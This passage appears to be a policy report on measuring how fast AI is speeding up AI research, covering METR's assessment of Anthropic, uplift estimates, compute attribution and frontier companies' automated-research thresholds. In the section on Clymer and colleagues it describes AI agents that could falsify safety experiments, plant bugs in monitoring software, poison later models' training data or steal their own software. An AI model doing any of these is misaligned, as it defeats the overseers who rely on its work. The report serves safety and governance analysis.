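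The same month, METR (2026) described its own, larger survey, which asked people how much more value they produced because of AI. Value and speed can differ a lot. Someone who uses AI to build an elaborate dashboard in an hour instead of a week has worked much faster but may have added very little value, since nobody would have built the dashboard without AI.

Anthropic reported that its contributors each added eight times as much code per day to the company's codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what this implies for researchers' total output. The simplest version of the estimate assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. Under these assumptions, eight times the code implies √8, or about 2.8, times the research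 output per person.

The answer hardly changes if code and other work substitute for each other more or less easily than the simplest version assumes. If they substitute poorly, researchers move their time out of coding and into whatever is holding them up, so it takes a huge speed-up per hour of coding to produce eight times the code. If they substitute well, researchers spend more of their time coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough. Kwa's equations give the following figures, where an elasticity of 1 is the simplest version:

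| Elasticity of substitution between code and other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Uplift to the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 2.9 times |

The calculation is more sensitive to what counts as code. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for their tasks when they used AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4 and the uplift to about 2.1. Kwa quotes a colleague, Nate Rush, who thought that AI might be 1.5 times as wordy and that half the code might have very little value. Under those assumptions, the increase in useful code is about 2.7 times and the uplift is 1.6.

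Kwa settled on an uplift of about 2.5, partly because of when the increase in code happened. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, then rose to 8 times that level within six months. AI probably already wrote most of the code by the end of 2025, so wordiness can hardly explain the later rise. The case for an uplift of at least 2 seems reasonable, although it rests on one company's count and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree. Lines of code would be close to useless as an official pacing variable, because a company could change the count within a week by telling its agents to write more tersely.

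### What company accounts could show

Spending is harder to manipulate. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for automated AI research, several of which a company could calculate from its own records. One is the capital share of research spending, which is the share spent on computing power and other equipment instead of people. If AI systems replace researchers, this share should rise as money moves from salaries to the chips that run those systems. Related metrics are the number of researchers and how a company divides its computing power.

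A company that spends $1 billion on research staff and $3 billion on research compute has a capital share of 75%. If it doubles the compute budget, the share rises to 86%. The rise would be the same whether the extra $3 billion paid for AI agents that do research, for larger experiments designed by people, or for chips that had become more expensive. Because the share started high and cannot pass 100%, it can't rise much during the period when automation matters most. Separate figures for the compute that runs AI agents and the compute that runs their experiments would be more informative.

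The 14 metrics are proposals, and companies have to collect most of the data. Chan, Padarath and colleagues think the spending and headcount figures are relatively easy to track, and suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps with only industry-wide totals made public. They do not expect any single metric to be enough. For example, they would worry if AI were making more of the high-stakes decisions while people were finding more defects in its work.

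That example belongs to a second group of metrics, which track the gap between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automated research could widen the gap by producing more code and experiments than people can review, or narrow it by freeing people's time and supplying better monitoring tools. For someone who wants to pace AI so that people stay in control of it, this gap may be a better thing to watch than speed, though it is much harder to measure.

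Outsiders without access to the accounts sometimes use revenue. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, leaving out Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But combined growth can rise even if no company speeds up, because OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic was becoming a larger part of the total. For example, if one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold every year, and another starts with 1 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold, then 4.9-fold, then 6.4-fold.

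### How fast are capabilities growing?

The remaining approach is to measure whether models improve more per month than they used to, as they should if AI is speeding up research. The best evidence comes from inside one company.

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on training compute, headcount, AI use and benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models. They did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's systems. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis.

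METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but did not mention that the estimate covered only well-specified tasks.

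The measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. The index estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so researchers can compare old and new models even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

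The interval covers only the statistical noise in one way of analysing the data. Across other analysis choices, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers, and offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic's benchmarks are also running out of hard questions, so the index is least reliable for the newest models.

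*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, at Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. The newer internal models rule out that interpretation, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A public authority that relied on released models would have noticed the acceleration later, or not at all.

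METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but said this estimate was substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably influenced the first part of the speed-up, in late 2025, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life". METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

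Readers cannot check much of this, because the public evidence consists of one index and the judgement of people who saw more. Anthropic used its right to remove non-public information to redact most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose the redactions, but it warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

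METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could cost it future access to companies. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Still, METR's circle had not been predicting this conclusion. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up this year of only a factor of 1.15 to 1.3. Anthropic reported in April that it was well short of a doubling, and about six weeks before METR's report it put the factor at 1.5 or more.

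Epoch AI, which has no models of its own to promote, found an acceleration that began earlier. It coincided with the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new training method can thus speed up progress without AI doing much of the research. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so it already includes much of that faster period, and the doubling is a further increase.

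### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but it did not rule out faster growth in research compute. Tadepalli starts from this gap to argue that AI's share is below half, in these steps:

1. Research output follows Greenblatt's formula, labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.
2. Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive. They now have K times as many ideas to test, so an extra chip is worth more to the company than before.
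3. The company buys chips until an extra one is again worth only what it costs. If the price stays constant, that happens when research compute has also grown K-fold.
4. Output has then risen by K^0.55 × K^0.45, which equals K. Measured in logarithms, 55% of the increase comes from AI's help to researchers and 45% from the added compute.
5. METR credited AI with 80% of the acceleration. Splitting that 80% in the same proportions gives AI 44% and research compute 36%. Other factors keep the remaining 20%.

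The interviews give this some support. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes an Anthropic researcher as being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". Another described trying ten ideas at once to see which worked, and testing each one requires chips.

Step 3 is the weak one, as Tadepalli accepts. Chips are scarce, and a company that wants more of them for research must outbid others or take them from training and from paying customers. If each extra chip costs more than the last, the company stops buying sooner and AI's share goes up. The formula gives these results:

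| Rise in the cost of an extra chip each time research compute doubles | AI's part of the split with compute | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 44% |
| 15% | 63% | 50% |
| 100% | 78% | 62% |
| 150% | 81% | 64% |

So the claim that AI's share is below half fails if the cost of an extra chip rises by more than about 15% per doubling, a small increase for a year of chip shortages. The broader point holds even if that cost doubles each time, because research compute would still deserve about 18 of METR's 80 percentage points. Tadepalli would also be wrong if Anthropic had been slow to reallocate its chips. But for AI's share to be 80%, Anthropic would have to have made, a year after the acceleration began, less than a third of the adjustment that was in its interest. Tadepalli finds that very hard to believe of a company whose leaders think constantly about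 how to use their computing power.

The dispute is partly about what "cause" means. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers faster, then AI caused both the faster research and the extra chips, and in that sense METR's 80% can be correct. Tadepalli's split instead estimates how much of the acceleration would have remained if Anthropic had been unable to get more chips for research. That estimate is more useful for choosing a policy, which is why Tadepalli concludes that the finding favours rules that restrict research compute.

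METR's public account does not include how much Anthropic's research compute grew between October 2025 and October 2026, a figure that would settle most of this. METR had also planned to check how the company divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

### From a doubling to superintelligence

Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment or see the redacted parts, asked how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if AI has doubled the company's overall progress.

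Larger training runs also contribute to AI progress, so algorithmic progress has to speed up by more than overall progress does. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve 2.5 times as fast to double the overall rate if they normally supply two thirds of progress, and 3 times as fast if they normally supply half. Cotra used 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it.

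Cotra assumed that labour and experiments matter equally for finding better algorithms, so that output rises with the square root of labour when the computing power for experiments does not speed up. Raising output 2 to 3 times would then require 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raised this estimate to about 10 times because Anthropic had been using up the easier ideas at the faster rate for months. Cotra noted that this agreed well with the uplift of about 12 times that Anthropic staff had informally reported from internal models.

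The agreement depends on the assumption about experiments. If Anthropic expanded its research compute in step with its researchers' productivity, as Tadepalli argues, a labour uplift of 2 to 3 would have been enough, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. That is close to Kwa's figure of about 2.5 for the spring, though Kwa counted only AI's help with code. The staff's twelvefold estimate would then be much too high, which would be unsurprising given the record of such self-reports. METR's doubling is consistent with either account.

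Cotra's naive extrapolation of the trend leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. For that to happen, each improvement in the models must keep speeding up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and no other constraint, such as chips or the length of training runs, can start to limit progress. Estimates differ on whether the loop can sustain itself. METR found no upcoming bottleneck, but its finding covers only the next year and rests largely on redacted evidence.

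Benjamin Todd got similar dates from different data. Mowshowitz reports that Todd extrapolated Anthropic's figures for the share of research work that AI does, and expected Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027 and come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. This agreement supports the method less than it seems to, because both forecasts extrapolate from about a year of data from the same company. The forecasts should have wide error bars, but they are still a strong reason to want a reliable measure soon, because if the extrapolation is even roughly right, there will not be time to develop one later.

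### How precise could a pacing variable be?

Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold at a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI. According to Cotra, the company said in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" that threshold, but Cotra interprets METR's assessment to mean that Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is consistent with both views. On the same evidence, progress on well-specified tasks is probably faster than before, but very unlikely to be four times as fast. Current measurements could therefore distinguish broad bands, such as "about the old rate", "around double" and "several times faster", but not 1.8 from 2.2.

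Measurement is even less precise if a rule counts only the speed-up that AI causes. One way to estimate this is to multiply the extra progress above the old rate by AI's share of it. METR's central estimates put the extra progress at 0.9 times the old rate and AI's share at 80%, which gives an AI-caused speed-up of 1.7 times. With Tadepalli's 44% share, it is 1.4 times. Using both ends of the confidence interval widens the range to about 1.2 to 2.4. A rule based on total speed would avoid this extra uncertainty, but it would also respond if progress sped up only because a company bought more chips. That may not be a drawback for a policy meant to give society time.

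A rule would also have to specify the baseline and the method of analysis in advance, because otherwise a company could choose the ones that suited it. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis. A baseline that began before reasoning models would probably make the current acceleration look larger. METR lists an unusually slow baseline among the reasons its estimate might be too high.

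Some of the uncertainty would be easy to remove without new science. Outside evaluators could test internal models at regular intervals on private tasks, and companies could confidentially report how much computing power they devote to experiments and to running AI researchers. Testing research judgement does require new science, and until someone develops good tests, every measure will capture coding and mathematics better than the choice of what to study.

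Even with better data, a change in the rate of progress would become visible only after several models. If the rate had doubled, six months of waiting for confirmation would bring as much progress as a year at the old rate. A regulator trying to avoid false alarms would act even later. If it waited until the lower end of an interval like METR's passed 2x, the central estimate would already be about 2.5x. To act when the rate doubles, it would have to set a lower trigger and accept that it would sometimes act too early.

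## Where do AI companies set their thresholds for automated research?

Several AI companies set thresholds for automated research in their frontier safety policies, voluntary documents that list the dangerous abilities a company watches for and what it will do if a model has them. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had such a policy by December 2025. Six of them treated automated AI research as a threat in itself: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and the coding company Magic.

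Some of these thresholds are based on what a model can do, such as whether it could replace a research team, and others on how fast AI is progressing. Capability thresholds give earlier warning, but only measuring the speed of progress shows whether it has accelerated.

The table covers the three companies with the most detailed definitions. Anthropic's are from version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, and OpenAI's are from April 2025. Google DeepMind's are from version 3.0 of its policy, the version used in METR's comparison.

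| Threshold | What the company measures | Baseline | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, substitution | Whether models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost | Its own staff | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Stronger security, monitoring and alignment checks, with outside review; a delay only if conditions about rivals hold |
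| Anthropic, acceleration | Whether AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of AI | Fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much | Same | Same |
| OpenAI, High | How much a model helps OpenAI's researchers | 2024 | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | Whether a research agent is superhuman, or progress is five times as fast for several months | 2024, for the speed | Same | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
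| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Whether use of a model has substantially accelerated AI progress | "Historical rates" | Google | Stronger security and safeguards on deployment |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Whether a model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities | Cost of that team | Google | Same |

### Anthropic's doubling

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. Its examples are energy, robotics, weapons and AI. For now Anthropic assesses only AI research, partly because that field is easier to evaluate and probably suits current models best. The company also argues that faster AI research could make every other danger in the policy develop very quickly.

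Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five. It also considers it met if AI progress accelerates dramatically, for which two things must be true:

- Overall capabilities are advancing, or Anthropic expects them to advance, at twice the baseline rate. The baseline is both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it saw, over at least three model generations, before AI contributed much to research.
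- Automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly gain, because gains multiply. In Anthropic's example, training compute triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain in total. A year at double that rate would bring an 81-fold gain.

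Doubling researchers' productivity would fall well short of this. With Greenblatt's preferred exponents and no extra research compute, it would make overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast.

Anthropic has changed the definition repeatedly, as its changelog and its version history (Anthropic, 2026) show:

| Date | Version | Test for automated research |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1.0 | No separate test, but a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive unaided |
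| October 2024 | 2.0 | A model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, or can dramatically accelerate progress |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | These become two separate thresholds |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | AI can compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one; the entry-level test disappears |
| April 2026 | 3.1 | The doubling refers to overall capabilities, not researchers' productivity |
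| July 2026 | 3.4 | Actual progress has to double; it is not enough for AI to offset a slowdown |

In the March 2025 version, Anthropic estimated that effective training compute, which combines hardware with better algorithms, had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and early 2024. Doubling that rate therefore meant two years' growth in one, which is 35², or roughly 1,000-fold. The current baseline is the fastest sustained period, with no fixed dates. It is more demanding if that period was faster than the 2018–2024 average, which seems likely.

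The entry-level test gave an earlier warning, but it was hard to apply. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but noted that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it liked. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the test. It kept a separate threshold for misaligned systems with access to sensitive assets, so it still addressed the underlying safety concern, but it no longer had an intermediate measure of how far automation had gone. In version 3.4, Anthropic accepts that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds may be sensible.

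The July change settled whether the threshold is met when AI speeds up research while something else slows it down. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the rate of progress, but AI's help brings it back to normal. AI has doubled the rate compared with what it would have been without AI, but this does not meet the threshold under version 3.4.

That is reasonable for a policy meant to give society time, because advances are not arriving sooner than before. But it can miss automation. If a government restricted research compute, AI could take over nearly all the research while the pace of progress looked normal, and lifting the restriction could then cause a large, sudden speed-up.

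### What happened to the commitment to pause?

Before 2026, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0 of its policy, announced on 24 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

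Anthropic's reason is that the total risk depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stopped while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

This is a good argument against a long pause by one company in a close race. It is weaker against a short pause, which might set a leading company back only a little. Every competitor can use the same argument, and if they all do, no company's threshold will lead to a pause.

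The 2026 policy still contains two commitments to delay. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross the automated research threshold:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
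- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will delay as needed until it matches their safety standards.

Neither covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, or in which Anthropic cannot tell whether any are. A commitment would be hardest to keep in those situations, and arguably that is also when others would most want one. Anthropic says it remains free to pause in any circumstances and would strongly consider doing so, but that leaves the choice to the company at the time.

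Anthropic plans other measures regardless of what its competitors do. These include ambitious projects to protect its models from the best-resourced attackers, and comprehensive logs of its critical AI development work, which AI systems would search for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans systematic alignment assessments and risk reports with outside review. For the industry as a whole, it recommends that companies make a strong case that even states cannot steal their models and that even their own chief executives cannot misuse them.

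At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on each risk report. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

OpenAI may also lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It would have to acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the other developer, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase overall risk.

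### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes self-improvement a separate category, beside cybersecurity and biological and chemical capabilities. The first version, from December 2023, included it in a wider category called model autonomy. OpenAI separated it because a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities could be hard to track and have severe effects that are hard to predict.

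A model reaches OpenAI's High level for self-improvement if it raises OpenAI researchers' productivity over its 2024 level as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that High self-improvement capability triggers only security controls, whereas High cybersecurity capability also triggers safeguards against misuse.

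*OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents were doing three days of work for every day its human researchers did. At face value, that is more than one assistant per researcher. However, the figure measures the amount of work done, while the High level depends on how much the work helps. Three days of routine debugging may help a researcher less than one good day of an experienced engineer's work.

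A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise this by either of two signs. The earlier sign is an AI agent that is superhuman as a research scientist. The later sign is a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3, which would take four weeks at that pace instead of about twenty.

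OpenAI says it will halt further development at the Critical threshold until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard, which is the strongest response of the three companies. The threshold also applies to something OpenAI is trying to build. The first of three main goals in OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026) includes building an automated AI researcher and finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop.

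OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company wanted safeguards that cover training as well as deployment. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a training run is safe enough to continue. The company was still working on a framework to codify the guidelines. The rewrite appears to be unfinished, and OpenAI still used the old levels when it released its model GPT-6 Astra in September.

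Astra is also an example of how OpenAI has treated a Critical finding in practice, though the finding concerned hacking and not research. In August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in the model. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that after this finding and the Hugging Face attack, the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on models it intended to deploy. It also put its largest planned run on hold. Some training and testing of Astra continued under stricter security.

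OpenAI then released Astra, which OpenAI (2026) called its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. That finding led to a partial, temporary slowdown while the company strengthened its safeguards. A Critical finding for self-improvement might lead to a similar slowdown.

### Can anyone tell whether OpenAI has reached Critical?

One of OpenAI's criteria for tracking a category of capability is that the capability can be measured. Critics say that its Critical level for self-improvement fails this test. OpenAI does not define a "generational improvement", explain how to compare one with progress in 2024, or say how many months "several" means. It also does not name a benchmark for a superhuman research scientist. Without these details, nobody could show that OpenAI was wrong if it denied having reached the level.

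The critics also think the measurements may be too noisy. They cite an Epoch AI estimate of how long training algorithms take to double in efficiency, which has a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They suggest that a fivefold acceleration over a few months might fall within that kind of uncertainty.

The objection about noise seems too strong. Researchers can be more certain about whether a long-run rate has changed than about the rate itself, because many errors affect the earlier and later periods alike and cancel out in the comparison. METR's estimates for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate across all its methods of analysis, far below five times. Researchers with access to a company's internal models could probably recognise a sustained fivefold acceleration using present methods.

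OpenAI's best reply to the remaining objections is that a threshold does not need an exact measurement if the company responds to unclear evidence with more caution. Its 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's decisions as holistic judgements based on all the available evidence. It adds that OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, as the company later did with Astra.

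This answers much of the complaint about the superhuman research scientist threshold, which may be impossible to test precisely. It works less well for "several months", since OpenAI could always wait for another month of data. OpenAI also says it has treated doubt this way but doesn't promise to do so every time, and it makes the judgement itself.

Outsiders had trouble applying the Critical level even in cybersecurity, where the evidence is more concrete. After the attack on Hugging Face, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if the attack did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold worked. The critics found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 listed several outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement. The lack of outside evaluators may be the most serious gap, because a vague threshold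 is much less of a problem when someone independent applies it.

Another criticism is that the later sign comes too late. If "several months" means six, AI research at five times the old speed would make two and a half years of progress at the 2024 rate in that time. At four weeks per generation, OpenAI would have gone through about six generations of models before the condition was met. The superhuman research scientist could trigger a halt sooner, but by then AI would already do research better than people.

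The critics would instead halt development when an independent body finds that a model's time horizon has reached two months, roughly how long they think a good researcher needs to write a paper accepted by a leading AI conference. This threshold would be clearer and would probably be reached earlier, but METR's earlier tests were already running short of suitable tasks for measuring time horizons of twelve hours.

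### Google DeepMind and the other companies

Google DeepMind's acceleration level is based on speed but sets no numerical threshold, so a company could reasonably argue either way about whether a 30% speed-up was substantial. The level also gives no dates for "historical rates", which leaves the choice of baseline open.

The automation level is more clearly defined. A model reaches it if it can do all the work of any Google research team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost. Outsiders would still need Google's help to check this, because they don't know what those teams do or what they cost.

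Google describes the underlying risk as misuse of models that can accelerate AI progress, which could let someone obtain or spread other powerful models unsafely. This is a good reason to guard the models against theft, but less clearly a reason for Google to slow its own research. METR does, however, list Google DeepMind among eight companies whose policies include conditions for halting development.

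Microsoft sets its Critical level at a model that can automate all AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labour, causing a major acceleration. Its High level is much lower, and a model reaches it by completing general tasks that would take a person several days or by handling the vast majority of coding tasks as well as an expert. Amazon sets its threshold at a model that can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks.

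Meta has no separate threshold for automated research, but treats it as something that could increase other dangers and considers it when testing for them. xAI's policy covers malicious use and loss of control and relies heavily on benchmark scores. For loss of control, one of its conditions for deployment is that a model lies in fewer than half the cases on an honesty test, which a model could pass even if it did all of xAI's research.

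### Do any of these thresholds limit speed?

None of these companies sets a maximum speed for AI progress. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a threshold that involves speed, but crossing it triggers safeguards or a halt and doesn't require the company to bring the speed back down. Anthropic's policy would require the same measures at four times the baseline speed as at twice the baseline. OpenAI's halt ends once the company has specified and met its Critical standard, and progress could then resume at five times the 2024 rate or more.

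There is a reasonable case for requiring a halt until safeguards are ready, rather than limiting the speed of research. If a company can show that its models are secure and under control, speed may matter much less, and a limit would delay useful work as well as dangerous work. A halt also gives the company a strong incentive to finish its safeguards.

A company's safeguards protect mainly against theft or misuse of its models and misbehaviour by them. They do not give hospitals, courts or legislatures more time to adapt to what the models can do. A threshold for pacing would need to specify an acceptable rate of AI progress and oblige someone to slow progress to that rate when it is exceeded.

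### Strong research ability as a deadline

Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, proposed a different use for such thresholds. After a two-day workshop with 20 participants from academia, industry, civil society and government, they argued that strong autonomous research ability is a natural deadline for safeguards, which should be ready before AI reaches that level. They called their two thresholds communication tools and did not intend them to trigger any action automatically.

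The first threshold is the point at which AI agents do most of a company's internal research and engineering. By then, they argue, developers should thoroughly understand how their systems are trained and tested, and be able to detect agents that misuse computing power. After that point, people may depend on AI systems for evidence that AI is safe. Agents doing that much of the work could falsify safety experiments, put bugs into monitoring software, or plant dangerous goals in the training data of later models.

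This argument holds even if a shortage of chips keeps progress at its old speed, because agents doing most of the work would have the same opportunities for sabotage. It therefore supports watching how much of the research AI does as well as how fast the research moves.

The second threshold is the point at which agents could improve to catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with little human help and less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. "Catastrophic" here means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. By then, companies should be reporting such risks to their governments quickly and have enough security to stop both spies and the AI systems themselves from stealing the software. Clymer and colleagues accept that AI may never cross this threshold, if improvements in software alone turn out to be too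 slow or to need too much computing power.

They define the first threshold as the point at which a company would lose more productivity by giving up AI agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. An uplift of two is roughly enough, because losing it would halve everyone's output. Kwa's estimate of about 2.5 would therefore put Anthropic past this threshold by the spring of 2026.

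Clymer and colleagues also thought that most safety practices needed more than two years of preparation. A company that began in April 2025 would have finished no earlier than spring 2027, about a year too late. The main difficulty with using an ability as a deadline is that nobody knows in advance when AI will reach it. This is also a reason to prefer an early warning, like the entry-level test that Anthropic gave up.

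### What the law requires

Neither European nor Californian rules set a numerical threshold for automated research. Companies can sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show how they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories must assess risks including loss of control, which can arise from sources such as self-improvement and AI that autonomously creates or improves other AI. For each such risk, they must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, but they choose where the tiers lie.

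California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and comply with a safety framework that describes the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk of a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Faster research is not itself such an incident, though a faster-improving model might later cause one.

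The duty to comply could give a voluntary threshold legal force, but Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with the most specific speed thresholds, keep separate documents for these laws. Anthropic addresses the California thresholds in its compliance frameworks. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* for both California and the EU, and lists self-improvement there under loss of control. The highest of the three tiers is a model that outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods and can evade monitoring. The tiers don't include OpenAI's fivefold speed test, the part of its policy closest to a limit on pace, which is in a document that OpenAI did not write to satisfy the law.

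## What happened when Anthropic reached its threshold?

In February 2026, Anthropic judged the risk from its models automating research to be very low. In November, it told prospective investors that it had met its threshold for automated research. METR reviewed the company's reasoning twice during this period, which left an unusually full public record of how a company applies such a threshold to itself.

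### The February report and the staff survey

Anthropic publishes a risk report on its models every three to six months. In the first, dated February, the company argued that neither Claude Opus 4.6 nor any weaker Anthropic model was likely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It reasoned that if Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, it was nowhere near automating AI research, which the company used as an early proxy for other fields. Opus 4.6 already scored too high on most of the company's tests of autonomous work for them to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

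The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May, lists several faults in the survey:

- The lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 45% had to give the same answer as one who put it at zero.
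- Five of the 16 at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic messaged them to clarify, and reported that they had either had a different or easier threshold in mind or become more pessimistic on reflection. It did not follow up in this way with people whose answers implied low risk. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges.
- One of the five never answered the question directly. Anthropic still reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.
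- Anthropic told respondents that it would use the survey to rule the threshold in or out, and labelled the key table as being about capabilities it did not expect to see. METR thought this might nudge people towards understating what the model could do.

METR also thought the survey, which asked about replacing staff, missed an important possibility. AI might write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse all the results while people still chose what to study. Progress could then be far faster even though no model had replaced the researchers.

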